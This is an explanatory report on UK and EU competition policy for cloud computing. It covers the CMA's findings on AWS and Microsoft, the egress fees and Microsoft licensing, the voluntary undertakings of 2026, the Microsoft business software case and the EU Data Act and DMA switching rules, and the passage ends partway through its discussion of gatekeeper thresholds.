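# UK and EU cloud competition rules as an alternative to separating the AI stack

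## Cloud lock-in and what the UK inquiries found

Cloud computing customers rent computing power, storage and software tools over a network instead of buying and running their own machines. Two American companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, lead the UK market, with Google a distant third. AI developers train and run large models on these rented computers. The cloud companies also sell access to AI models, offer their own AI services and invest in the developers.

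Some critics want cloud computing and AI models to have different owners. The UK and the European Union have so far preferred to regulate how cloud providers behave. The question is whether such rules are enough to protect competition without separating ownership.

An AI product depends on chips, cloud computing, models and applications, which are the layers of the AI stack. The cloud layer has two levels. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is raw computing, storage and networking, and platform as a service (PaaS) adds rented tools, such as databases, for building and running software. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the think tank CERRE, describes how a large cloud provider may sell an AI developer "accelerated compute" (computing on specialised chips), give it a route to customers and own part of it, all at once. The fear is foreclosure, where a company uses its control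 of one layer to keep rivals out of another.

An authority that finds such a problem can impose a conduct remedy, a rule on how a company must behave that leaves its ownership and structure unchanged. Examples include a cap on a fee and an interoperability remedy, which requires a company's services to work with those of rivals. Structural separation goes further and places two layers under different ownership, or in separate companies or units with limits on dealings between them. Conduct rules leave a company with a motive to favour its own services, so someone has to monitor its compliance. A change of ownership removes that motive, but customers lose whatever they gained from buying the layers together.

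### From Ofcom's study to the CMA's decision

Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened the UK inquiry in October 2022. The telecoms and broadcasting sectors it regulates had come to rely on the cloud. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study* (2023) put the UK market at £7.0 billion to £7.5 billion in 2022 and the combined share of AWS and Microsoft at 70 to 80%. It found that providers compete mostly for customers first moving into the cloud, by offering discounts and technical help. Customers then tend to place more and more of their work with the same provider. Ofcom suspected that charges for moving data out, technical obstacles and discounts for committed spending helped keep them there.

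On 5 October 2023 Ofcom referred the cloud services market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's general competition authority. In the *Cloud Services Market Study Terms of Reference* (2023), Ofcom had only to state "reasonable grounds to suspect" a problem, not prove harm. An independent CMA inquiry group then had to decide whether the suspicion was right. According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* page, the group published provisional findings on 28 January 2025 and its final decision on 31 July 2025.

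### Shares, switching and profits

The CMA, in its *Summary of final decision* (2025), concluded that competition in cloud services "is not working well". UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. AWS and Microsoft each held 30 to 40% of the IaaS market. In PaaS, Microsoft held 20 to 30% and AWS held 10 to 20%. Google had 5 to 10% of each market.

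These shares cover the UK and the European Economic Area together, which the CMA treated as one market. For the UK alone, the CMA's *Appendix E* gives AWS and Microsoft 60 to 80% of IaaS and PaaS revenue combined. The figures are approximate. *Appendix D* explains that, at the provisional stage, the inquiry group took revenue from the providers and market size from two research firms, IDC and Synergy. The providers mostly identified UK customers by billing address, which did not quite match the group's definition of a customer trading in the UK.

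Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. The CMA found that using two or more clouds at once, known as multi-cloud, is more common, chiefly among large customers, but that even they tend to keep most of their spending with one main provider. Profits are better evidence of lock-in than low switching, which proves little by itself because satisfied customers also stay.

The CMA compared the return on capital employed at AWS and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, with the cost of capital. Return on capital employed is a year's operating profit divided by the capital tied up in the business. For AWS, the inquiry group counted that capital as total assets minus bills owed to suppliers and money customers had paid in advance. The cost of capital is the return investors require for the risk they run, which the group put at 10 to 14%. In a competitive market, returns well above that cost should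 attract rivals, who compete the excess away. AWS has earned more than 20% every year since 2016. It earned 26% in 2024 even when the group deducted no liabilities, which gives the lowest possible return. Azure had earned more than 20% in each of the last three years studied.

AWS objected that the cost of capital should be based on Amazon's own tax rate and share-price risk, not on an average with Microsoft's. The group recalculated it that way with newer data and got 9.7 to 14.6%, which did not change its conclusion. The Azure figure is less certain because Microsoft could not supply a balance sheet for Azure, and the group had to allocate costs and some assets to it by revenue. All these returns are also worldwide, so they are better evidence that the two companies have market power in general than of how much British customers overpay. The CMA illustrated the possible overpayment only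 with a hypothetical in which UK customers would lose about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above the competitive level.

### How egress fees and technical differences hold customers

An egress fee is a charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. A customer that switches providers pays it once, on everything it has stored, while a customer that uses several clouds may pay it every month. Ofcom gave the example of a business that keeps its data in one cloud and pays a fee each time it sends data to a rival's analytics service. The price per gigabyte falls in steps as volume grows. In an example from the CMA's *Appendix M*, the first 100 or 200 gigabytes are free, the next 50 terabytes cost $0.05 a gigabyte and the 50 after that cost $0.04. At those prices, a customer that moves 100 terabytes a month beyond its free allowance pays about $4,500 a month.

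Actual spending on these fees is a poor guide to their effect, because a customer deterred by the fee never pays it. The inquiry group therefore applied list prices to real data on what UK customers stored and spent, to calculate what each would owe if it moved. For a single complete switch, over 90% of customers would pay less than 5% of their annual cloud spending per year if the bill were spread over a three-year contract. If the whole bill fell in one year, 70 to 90% would still pay less than 5%, depending on the provider. The smallest customers would pay proportionately more than the average.

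Regular transfers cost more. For a typical customer that spends between £10,000 and £20 million a year and moves 20–30% of its stored data each month, egress fees would range from under 5% of the monthly bill to 10–20%. If the customer moved half its data or slightly more, the top of the range would rise to 20–30%. Egress fees are therefore a more plausible obstacle to combining clouds than to leaving one. They cannot on their own explain why so few customers switch, and the CMA did not suggest that they do.

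AWS and Microsoft replied that many customers negotiate discounts, which list prices don't reflect. Another provider reported that multi-cloud customers typically move less than 10% of their data in a month. The inquiry group answered that they move so little partly because of the fee. That is a fair point, but it means nobody can say how much data would move without the fee. The providers also pointed to their free switching programmes. The CMA's *Appendix N* records that some of them introduced these programmes in response to the EU's Data Act. AWS's programme requires a customer to move all its data and work off AWS within 60 days, so it doesn't help customers that want to use two clouds.

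Ofcom thought it unlikely that egress fees only covered the cost of the network, because AWS, Microsoft and Google charged around five to ten times as much as some smaller providers, such as OVHcloud and Oracle, and a few providers charged nothing. The inquiry group reviewed company documents for the CMA's *Appendix P* and found no discussion of a need to recover costs through egress fees.

Technical barriers are harder to put a price on. Each provider's services have their own features and interfaces, the commands that other software uses to call on them. A firm that builds an application on one provider's database and access controls has to rework it before it will run elsewhere, and its engineers must learn the new system. Splitting the application between two clouds may slow it down, because data takes time to travel between them. Ofcom accepted that much of this comes from legitimate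 product development, and firms that rent only basic machines, or that package their software in portable "containers", can move more easily. But Ofcom also saw evidence that AWS and Microsoft sometimes gave rivals' services access to functions of their infrastructure late or not at all. It also suspected that security, monitoring and billing tools differed more than they needed to. An interoperability remedy could address these practices, but it could do much less about retraining engineers or the delay between clouds.

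The CMA's inquiry group disagreed with Ofcom about committed-spend discounts. Under these agreements, a customer promises to spend a set amount with one provider in return for a percentage discount that grows with the amount promised. Ofcom feared that customers would hesitate to give rivals any work if doing so put their discounts at risk. The group agreed that these discounts are widespread and can influence where customers place their work, but it found that rivals can match them profitably and so cleared them "in their current form and application".

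### Microsoft's software licences

Many businesses cannot or will not give up Windows Server, an operating system for servers, or SQL Server, a database program. AWS and Google need to offer these products to win those businesses as customers, and they must get them from Microsoft, their competitor.

A firm that already holds Windows Server licences for machines on its own premises can use them on Azure at no further licence fee if it qualifies for the Azure Hybrid Benefit. It cannot use them on AWS or Google. There it has to rent Windows Server again as part of the cloud service, and AWS or Google pays Microsoft for each use under a resale contract. But customers can bring existing SQL Server licences to all three clouds, so the dispute over SQL Server's price concerns customers who pay as they go.

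To show how much the resale price matters, the CMA's *Appendix T* calculates what Microsoft would pay for licences if it had to buy them from itself on a rival's terms. For each UK Azure customer that spent at least $10,000, the inquiry group multiplied the hours used in 2024 by the price in AWS's contract, then divided the result by what the customer had paid Azure. The columns for both products cover customers that use both.

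| Customer's yearly Azure spending | Windows Server licence as share of all Azure spending | Windows Server licence as share of spending on Windows machines | Both licences as share of all Azure spending | Both licences as share of spending on Windows machines and SQL Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $1m | 10–20% | 60–70% | 20–30% | 70–80% |
| $1m to $5m | 5–10% | 50–60% | 10–20% | 70–80% |
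| $5m to $10m | 5–10% | 50–60% | 10–20% | 80–90% |
| $10m to $20m | 5–10% | 60–70% | 5–10% | 80–90% |
| Over $20m | 5–10% | 70–80% | 5–10% | 90–100% |

For every $100 that an average customer in the largest group pays Azure for Windows machines, AWS would owe Microsoft $70 to $80 to host the same machines. Matching Azure's price would leave AWS $20 to $30 for hardware, electricity, staff and profit. Google, at its contract prices, would owe Microsoft $80 to $90. Few customers choose a cloud for their Windows machines alone, and few choose one for everything together, so the inquiry group gave most weight to values between those two extremes.

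A large licence bill can put AWS at a disadvantage because Azure's customers pay less for the same software. The group found that AWS pays Microsoft more for Windows Server than Azure customers pay under the Hybrid Benefit, and more for SQL Server than Azure's pay-as-you-go customers do. It redacted the figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the gap is.

Microsoft called the comparison meaningless, arguing that customers compare the combined price of a machine and its licence, never the price of the licence alone. It also argued that use of the Hybrid Benefit was declining, because the share of its UK Windows Server customers on Azure who used it had fallen from 40–50% in 2020 to 20–30% in 2023. The group measured usage instead of customers and found that the Hybrid Benefit's share of Windows Server use on Azure had risen from 30–40% in 2022 to 40–50% in 2024. Customers who used the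 benefit at all accounted for 70–80% of Azure spending. The group's measure is more relevant because providers compete for revenue.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft's licensing terms weaken AWS and Google as competitors. Estimates of the two companies' margins on services that include Microsoft software were "consistent with their partial foreclosure", though the CMA did not say the margins proved it. Customers also used some of the products far more on Azure than on the other two clouds, and the inquiry group thought the gap was too wide for licensing to have played no part. This is the closest the inquiry came to the concern about the AI stack, because Microsoft was using its hold on one layer against rivals in another, although the layer it held was ordinary business software.

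### What the CMA found about AI

The inquiry group examined how AI was affecting competition in cloud services. It did not set out to determine whether cloud providers were harming competition among AI developers, and its findings cannot settle that question.

The CMA found that AI had "yet to materially alter the competitive dynamics" of the cloud, rejecting some providers' argument that the rush for AI chips was opening up the market. Computing on AI chips is no substitute for ordinary cloud computing, and only a small number of customers, mainly AI model developers, bought it. A company that rents out AI chips therefore does not compete with AWS to host a retailer's databases. Sales of access to AI models were growing at Microsoft, AWS and Google but were still a small part of their business, and few customers chose a cloud for its AI.

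The group noted that all three were strong in both AI computing and AI services, partly through their partnerships with model developers, and that other cloud providers were much weaker. It made no finding that the partnerships did harm. It expected AI to matter more to customers over time, and said the effect on the three companies' relative positions would depend on how demand developed. These judgements are about the market in 2024 and early 2025, and AI changes quickly enough that they are already old.

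### The companies' objections and the recommendation

Both companies rejected the decision. In a statement carried by the trade publication Data Centre Review, Microsoft said that the market "has never been so dynamic and competitive", cited record investment and rapid change driven by AI, and complained that the recommendations left out Google. AWS said that the group had disregarded "clear evidence of robust competition" in IT services. Its economists, Charles River Associates, had made part of this argument a year earlier in their *Economic response to the CMA's Competitive Landscape Working Paper* (2024). They argued that customers can keep work on their own premises or move it there, and that this puts heavy pressure on cloud prices.

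The CMA accepted some of this. Some prices had fallen, customers praised the quality and innovation they received, and AWS had lost share since 2020 while Microsoft gained it. But customers also saw advantages in the cloud over their own machines and were relying on it more each year. Heavy investment can benefit customers and still deter newcomers who have to match it. The group also looked at capacity and at where new customers were going, and concluded that AWS and Microsoft were likely to keep their lead. Sustained high returns support that conclusion. But lock-in can't fully explain the evidence on new customers, because they are not yet locked in. Scale and a broad range of services also attract them, and easier switching would leave those advantages in place.

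Google's share was far smaller, and its cloud business first made a profit in 2023. That did not satisfy CISPE (2025), a trade body for European cloud providers, which shared Microsoft's complaint about Google, but for the opposite reason. CISPE thought the decision treated the matter as a dispute among large companies and largely ignored smaller local ones.

In the end the inquiry group found three sources of harm: a concentrated market that is hard to enter, commercial and technical barriers to switching and multi-cloud use, and Microsoft's licensing. It ordered no remedies. It had considered using its own powers against egress fees, technical barriers and the licensing terms, but provisionally decided against it in the CMA's *Appendix W* of January 2025. Instead it recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have strategic market status (SMS) in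 cloud services. This designation, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, lets the CMA set rules for one firm in one digital activity. Pinsent Masons noted in *CMA seeks to enhance competition and customer choice in UK cloud infrastructure* that the designation implies no wrongdoing.

The group reasoned that a rule on technical standards or licence prices is easy to get wrong at first, and that under the newer regime the CMA could monitor a rule, revise it and keep it in step with the EU's Data Act. It called its recommendations the only effective way to deal with all the harms it had found. But they depended on a decision by the board. Macfarlanes reported in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions around* (2026) that on 31 March 2026 the board chose not to open either cloud investigation and opened one into Microsoft's business software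 instead.

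## The UK approach: voluntary changes and rules for individual firms

In place of the cloud investigations that the inquiry group had recommended, the CMA's board asked AWS and Microsoft to change voluntarily.

The case for this approach is that it is quick and can fit one company's circumstances. A general law has to suit every provider it covers, and legislators are slow to rewrite it when technology changes. Breaking up a company takes longer still and is hard to undo. A regulator that deals with one company at a time can ask customers what stops them from switching, take their answers to the company and get some of the problems fixed within months. If that fails, it can still impose rules. The CMA wrote in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) that it "always retains the option to return to the more formal alternative if necessary".

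Customers had also told the CMA that they valued AWS's and Microsoft's new products and wanted solutions that preserved them. A company that designs its own changes is less likely to damage those products by accident. In The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Kip Meek, who had chaired the cloud inquiry, said that voluntary participation helps to limit the "unintended consequences of a remedy" and called the board's decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic".

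### How the SMS regime works

Negotiation of this kind works only if the companies take the CMA's formal powers seriously. Those powers come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and it has been able to use them since January 2025.

The CMA summarised the test for strategic market status in its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). The company must carry out a digital activity with a link to the UK, and its turnover must exceed a threshold. It must have "substantial and entrenched market power" in that activity, which the CMA must assess by looking at least five years ahead. It must also hold a position of strategic significance. A company can meet this last condition if it is large, if many other businesses depend on it, if it could extend its power into other activities, or if it can strongly influence how other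 companies behave.

The CMA has nine months to investigate and decide whether to designate a company, with extensions only in specific situations. Designation allows the CMA to write conduct requirements, which are binding rules for that company in that activity, but does not by itself oblige the company to change anything. Under the Act, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a conduct requirement. It can also make "pro-competition interventions", including orders to sell part of a business.

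In one of its first cases, the CMA took about 17 months to impose conduct requirements. It began the cases in January 2025 and designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms and Google for search in October 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition Regulatory Newsletter* (2026). In June 2026, eight months after designation, it imposed three conduct requirements on Google's search business, according to the CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*. For app stores, the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* describes these as due to start on 1 April 2026.

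### What AWS and Microsoft offered in March 2026

The CMA's board met on 25 March 2026. Its chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, had recused himself. On 31 March the CMA announced that both companies had taken or promised steps on egress fees and interoperability. The main ones for UK customers were these:

| Subject | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fees when switching | No fee for 180 days, up from 90 | No fee for 180 days, up from 60, including on Microsoft's premium network |
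| Egress fees for multi-cloud use | Charged at cost | Charged at cost on the standard network since September 2025, and now on the premium network too |
| Customer contracts | New terms apply automatically and at once | New terms within two months |
| Direct links between data centres | To Google imminently and Microsoft in summer 2026, with some free transfers | To AWS by summer 2026 and Google by early 2027 |
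| EU technical standards | Work with the CMA to bring the benefits to UK customers | Apply in the UK any standard Microsoft adopts under the EU's Data Act |
| Requests for interoperability | Routes already open to customers and rivals | New process for rivals within six months |
| Tools for managing several clouds | Better security tools within six months and more work on a shared management interface | Control panel already extended to cover more of Google's cloud |

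Both companies would waive the switching fee once a customer decided to move at least one service. Microsoft widened its definition of switching so that a customer could leave a single Azure service without paying an egress fee. The change to multi-cloud fees may matter more, because the inquiry had found egress fees a bigger obstacle to combining clouds than to leaving one. But the CMA published no price per gigabyte with the undertakings, so the saving depends on what each company counts as cost.

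Some of these changes resulted from the EU's Data Act rather than the CMA's work. Microsoft had already capped its standard multi-cloud fees to comply with the Act, and AWS had published details of its data formats to do the same. The March package put fee terms into UK contracts and added some steps, such as the longer switching period.

Slaughter and May described the undertakings as non-binding, so the CMA cannot fine either company for abandoning them. The egress terms are somewhat firmer because they are in customers' contracts, which customers can try to enforce. The promises to build links and management tools have no contractual backing.

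In *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026), Microsoft again objected that the cloud market was competitive. It added that Google, which had complained about Microsoft, was growing faster than Microsoft or Amazon at the end of 2025.

The board decided against an SMS case on cloud because it thought a case on business software would have more effect, sooner. The companies were already taking steps on egress fees and interoperability, although the board admitted that the effectiveness of these steps "remains to be seen". It had found no "material progress" on Microsoft's software licences. A business software case would let it act on the licences and also cover AI assistants, which Microsoft was building into the same products.

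The board also took account of government policy. Ministers had said that the UK cannot "own the AI stack", especially the layers that need the most capital, and should compete where it is already strong, such as in AI applications. Some members of Parliament wanted more support for domestic cloud providers, but the CMA said that such decisions were for the government. The CMA is therefore trying to make the computing layer easier for customers to use with other layers, rather than to change who owns it.

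### What the companies had delivered by October

The CMA published its first progress check on 16 October 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that AWS and Microsoft had dropped fees for customers moving their data to another provider. Both also accepted requests for better links between services and offered AI tools to help with a move.

AWS and Microsoft had begun to connect their data centres directly to those of rivals. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) lists connections to Google and Oracle, and one to Azure in public preview, a trial version open to customers. AWS had expected the Azure connection in the summer. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Multi-cloud with AWS and Azure just got a whole lot easier* that Microsoft had its own managed connection to AWS by the beginning of September. Only AWS started with Google,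 although Stanciuc described both companies as doing so. Microsoft had planned its Google link for early 2027.

AWS had also launched most of the tools it had promised. Customers could see security problems on AWS and other clouds on one screen and manage machines on several clouds from one system. AI agents from other companies could sign in to AWS through a common standard. This is Amazon's own account, and launching a tool doesn't prove that customers use it. In March both companies had agreed to give the CMA figures on uptake.

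Some of the steps the CMA counted towards interoperability help customers join a cloud rather than leave one. AWS's IAM Policy Autopilot reads a program's code and writes the AWS access rules the program needs. Microsoft's migration agent mainly helps customers move work from their own premises to Azure. The CMA offered only a forecast that such agents would help with moves between clouds, though AI coding tools may well reduce the engineering work.

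The CMA also wanted both companies to make it easier for customers to manage logins and access across different clouds, and to let systems move between providers without extra work. It planned another update in spring 2027 and did not rule out an SMS investigation into cloud services. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft welcomed a CMA finding that its cloud position did not warrant designation. But the CMA has never opened the investigation in which it would formally test whether designation is warranted.

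### Why the CMA asked about access management and Kubernetes

On 19 November 2026 the CMA began a call for evidence on Kubernetes and identity and access management (IAM), with responses due by 3 December. EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) reported that the questionnaire also asked how easily developers could switch clouds, and that the CMA particularly wanted answers from people with technical experience. Price lists include egress fees but not the time it takes to rebuild a system on another cloud, which only the engineers who do the work know.

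IAM controls what each person and program may do in a cloud. Suppose a retailer runs a stock-control program on AWS. One rule lets the program read a database but not change it, and another lets three engineers restart the program. These rules refer to AWS services and use AWS's format. If the retailer moves to Azure, its engineers have to rewrite them, and a mistake could stop the program or expose private data. If the retailer uses both clouds, it has to maintain two sets of rules and make each cloud recognise users from the other.

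A bank that the CMA identified only as Banking Provider 1 said that integrating access management across providers would make systems more portable and help it comply with regulation. AWS now offers part of this integration. In November 2025 it introduced a feature that lets programs on AWS use their AWS identity to sign in to outside services, so customers no longer have to set up separate credentials each time. Customers still have to specify what those programs may do in the other cloud.

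Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs packaged in containers. An engineer specifies which containers to run and how many copies, and Kubernetes spreads them across machines, replaces any that fail and can add more when demand rises. It works in much the same way on all the large clouds, so containers can move between them unchanged. But many customers rent a version that their cloud provider manages, and they connect it to that provider's storage, networking and IAM. Engineers have to rebuild those connections when they move to another cloud, so a customer that chooses portable software can still depend heavily on one provider.

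### The Microsoft business software case

The CMA opened its SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. The investigation covers five kinds of product: Office applications such as Word, Outlook and Teams; Windows for personal computers; Windows Server; database software, mainly SQL Server; and security software, including the tools that control who can sign in to a company's systems. The CMA estimated that more than 20 million people in the UK relied on these products at work.

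In May the CMA was considering whether to treat all five products as a single activity, because organisations combine them into one working environment. If it did, it would assess Microsoft's market power across the whole group, so strong competition in one product would be less likely to prevent Microsoft's designation.

The CMA had heard that customers could not always combine Microsoft's software effectively with other companies' products. It set out to examine whether Microsoft limits customers' choice by selling products in bundles, restricting interoperability or choosing default settings that favour its own services. It also had to judge whether AI would weaken or strengthen Microsoft's position over the next five years.

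On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft, having provisionally concluded that it met the SMS test. The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns* (2026) reported that the CMA had found Microsoft to have strong positions in all five areas and was concerned about bundling and high switching costs. More than one million UK businesses and public bodies use the products, according to a CMA figure in Salvador's *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (2026). The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA had made no final decision when it published the responses on 2 December. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) page gives 13 February 2027 as the legal deadline.

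Cloud licensing is one of the first subjects the CMA wants to take up if it confirms the designation. A conduct requirement could limit how much more Microsoft charges AWS and Google for its software than it charges Azure's customers. So far the CMA has proposed only to gather more evidence and consider what to do. If it moved from designation to rules as quickly as it did with Google's search business, it would introduce a rule on licences in about October 2027, more than two years after the inquiry group's finding.

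The AI part of the case concerns Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It covers Copilot features in applications such as Word and Excel and assistant features in the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app. In May the CMA had not yet decided how many of Microsoft's other AI products to include. The CMA is concerned that customers may not be free to choose AI tools other than Copilot, and it plans to check whether they are. An assistant is most useful at work when it can read a user's documents and emails and act inside the programs that hold them. If Microsoft gave Copilot better access to those programs than it gave a rival, the rival could lose customers even if its AI model were better.

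This would protect competition among AI applications, but it would not directly affect the terms on which AWS, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to AI developers, or the stakes these companies hold in those developers.

Microsoft opposes designation. In June Microsoft (2026) told the CMA that it operated in a "vigorously competitive environment". According to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), Microsoft later said that the scope was too broad and that customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them. It also argued that commercial success is not evidence of entrenched market power. Success alone is not enough to show such power, so the CMA also has to look at switching costs and barriers to entry.

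Many other companies want the CMA to designate Microsoft. *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reported that 25 organisations had backed designation by June. Google supports it, as does the Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group that includes Google. Google has cited the European Commission's 2004 remedy on Windows Server as a precedent. The coalition has cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing costs the UK public sector about £60 million a year. The CMA has made no such finding, and Google would gain directly from cheaper licences.

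### The dispute over the CMA's choice

Critics say that the CMA found market power but imposed no binding remedy. The inquiry group had left remedies to the SMS regime, which the board then decided not to use on cloud services. In December 2026, four years after Ofcom began its study, neither AWS nor Microsoft was subject to a binding CMA rule on the cloud, and AWS did not face an investigation that could lead to one.

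Civo, a British cloud provider that competes with AWS and Microsoft, has been among the most outspoken critics. Its chief executive, Mark Boost, said in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS framework "will not provide real impact". Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition was more willing to give the companies a chance, but wanted "swift action" if they broke their promises. Smaller providers also have reason to complain that the first direct links connect the largest clouds to one another. AWS and Microsoft said they would consider connecting to others, and AWS has since added Oracle, another large provider.

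The law firm Steptoe, in *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, called the cloud settlement "exceptional", even for a regulator that had come to prefer negotiation. AWS and Microsoft made their commitments before the CMA had opened a cloud case, whereas Apple and Google made theirs after designation, when the CMA could already write rules for them.

The CMA replies that this approach gave customers some benefit sooner, and the dates support that claim. AWS's new contract terms applied immediately, while an SMS investigation that began in May 2026 might not have produced even a designation until February 2027. The CMA also assigned a team to check that the companies do what they promised, and it is pursuing the licensing problem through the case against Microsoft.

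It is less clear that customers got what they most needed. The companies made their firmest promises on egress fees, where EU law was already putting pressure on them, and those fees are only part of the reason customers stay. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argue that ending egress fees does little for competition and that legislators should tackle the way large providers bundle their products. Negotiation over licences, where Microsoft had more to lose, produced nothing that satisfied the CMA. The CMA had examined IAM as a possible barrier in *Technical barriers*, a working paper from the market investigation, but was still collecting evidence on it in late 2026.

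Returning to formal powers would also be slow. The market investigation is closed, so the CMA's main remaining threat is an SMS case. If the board were disappointed by the spring 2027 review and opened a case immediately, the nine-month investigation would end around the beginning of 2028, and the CMA would still have to write the rules.

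## The EU approach: switching rights and gatekeeper duties

Customers in the EU have a legal right to leave a cloud provider, so they do not depend on what AWS and Microsoft agree to offer. The Data Act gives customers of almost every cloud provider the same switching rights. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) adds duties for gatekeepers, which are companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated for a particular service. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a designation for any cloud service, so only the Data Act's rules applied.

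The main advantage of this approach is that everyone knows the rules in advance. Providers have to write switching rights into their contracts, and a customer can rely on its contract without waiting for a regulator to show that the market works badly. A UK inquiry of this kind took almost three years and ended without a binding rule. Providers also cannot withdraw these legal rights, the way they could withdraw a promise.

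The EU first tried voluntary industry codes of conduct on switching, known as SWIPO, but they had little uptake or effect, according to *The DMA meets the cloud* (Zoboli, 2026), a policy paper for IE University in Spain. The codes' failure contributed to the decision to make the rules binding.

Equal rules may still leave the largest companies with too much power. According to Zoboli, AWS, Microsoft and Google take an estimated 65 to 70% of cloud infrastructure revenue in Europe, while European providers' share has fallen from about 26% in 2017 to between 13 and 15%. The DMA lets the Commission impose stricter duties on a few companies without burdening their smaller rivals. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide sales for a breach, or 20% for repeat breaches, as Stan (2026) notes in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. It can also impose structural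 remedies for systematic breaches.

### Leaving a provider under the Data Act

The Data Act regulates "data processing services", which include IaaS, PaaS and some finished software that customers use online, according to Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025). The Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires every contract to let the customer start a switch with no more than two months' notice. The provider then has up to 30 days to complete the move, during which it must keep the service running, protect the data and give reasonable help. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve any remaining data, after which the provider must erase it. A customer that gives notice on 1 March should therefore have moved by 31 May and be able to retrieve its old data until the end of June.

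If the provider cannot finish the switch in 30 days for technical reasons, it must explain why within 14 working days of the request, and it may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once, for as long as it thinks it needs. A large company with hundreds of applications may find that extension more useful than the 30-day limit. According to DLA Piper (2025), the right to switch also covers contracts that customers signed before 12 September 2025, whatever length those contracts specify.

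Providers' technical duties depend on what they sell. An IaaS provider must take all reasonable measures to help the customer reach "functional equivalence", which means getting comparable results from the new service. Providers of PaaS and online software must open their interfaces free of charge to customers and to the new provider, and follow common technical standards once the EU has published them. Until then they only have to export the customer's data in a common, machine-readable format.

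The duty to reach equivalent results therefore applies where moving is easiest. A PaaS customer can export its data in a standard format but still has to rebuild the application that used it. Common standards would help, and in July 2025 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Zoboli says the completion date is uncertain. Providers will have at least 12 months after publication to comply, and the Act does not require them to develop new technology or hand over trade secrets.

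Services that a provider has mostly built for one customer and does not sell widely are exempt from the ban on switching charges and some of the technical duties. Trial versions are exempt from all the switching rules.

A bigger gap affects customers who leave before a fixed term ends. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, allows "proportionate early termination penalties". Suppose a company has promised to spend €3 million over three years in return for a discount, and wants to leave after one. It has the right to leave, but the provider may charge a penalty or try to take back the discount, either of which could cost far more than moving the data. Goodwin considers it an open question whether such terms are proportionate, and expects enforcement to focus on terms that discourage switching.

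The Commission has proposed amending the Act through its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) shows the draft changes of 19 November 2025 in the text of the Act. Zoboli still described the package as a proposal in June 2026. The rules described here are the ones the EU adopted in 2023.

### What happens to egress fees on 12 January 2027

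From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge customers switching fees, including egress fees. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch directly costs them. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) still gave 12 January as the date on 6 December 2026.

Article 34, a separate rule, covers customers that use two clouds at once. According to The Art of Service's *EU Data Act DA-Art.29*, the ban on charges does not apply to them. Their provider can still charge egress fees after January, but only to recover its own costs.

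At the list prices in the CMA's example, a customer that closes its account and moves 100 terabytes beyond its free allowance to a new provider would pay $4,500. Under the Data Act, it pays at most the provider's cost before 12 January 2027 and nothing from that date.

Another customer stays with its main cloud but sends 20 terabytes a month to a rival's analytics service. At the list price of $0.05 a gigabyte, it would pay $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. The Data Act reduces this charge to the provider's cost, both before and after 12 January.

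The Act does not specify that cost. Ofcom found that the largest providers charged around five to ten times as much as some smaller ones. If the smaller providers' prices are close to cost, the second customer should pay about $100 to $200 a month. A provider that used a high estimate of its costs could charge more, and a customer would struggle to prove the estimate wrong.

The January change also makes less difference than it seems to for customers leaving a provider, because AWS, Microsoft and Google had already introduced free switching in response to the Act. AWS and Microsoft later extended their terms for UK customers in their undertakings to the CMA. For EU customers, the January rule turns a waiver that the company could withdraw into a right. The law does less for customers that use several clouds together, although the UK inquiry found egress fees a more plausible obstacle for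 them than for customers that switch.

### How the Commission can designate AWS and Azure

The Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing on 18 November 2025, with help from the Dutch competition authority. Two concern whether AWS and Azure should become gatekeeper services. The third examines whether the DMA's rules are effective against harmful practices in the cloud, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon’s AWS and Microsoft Azure Face EU Probe Into Cloud Power* (2025).

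Cloud computing is one of the ten kinds of "core platform service" that the DMA covers. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper when its service passes thresholds that include 45 million monthly end users in the EU. Cloud services fall well short because, as Zoboli explains, the method in effect counts only the provider's direct customers, most of which are businesses. A bank that runs its app on AWS counts as one customer, however many people use the app.

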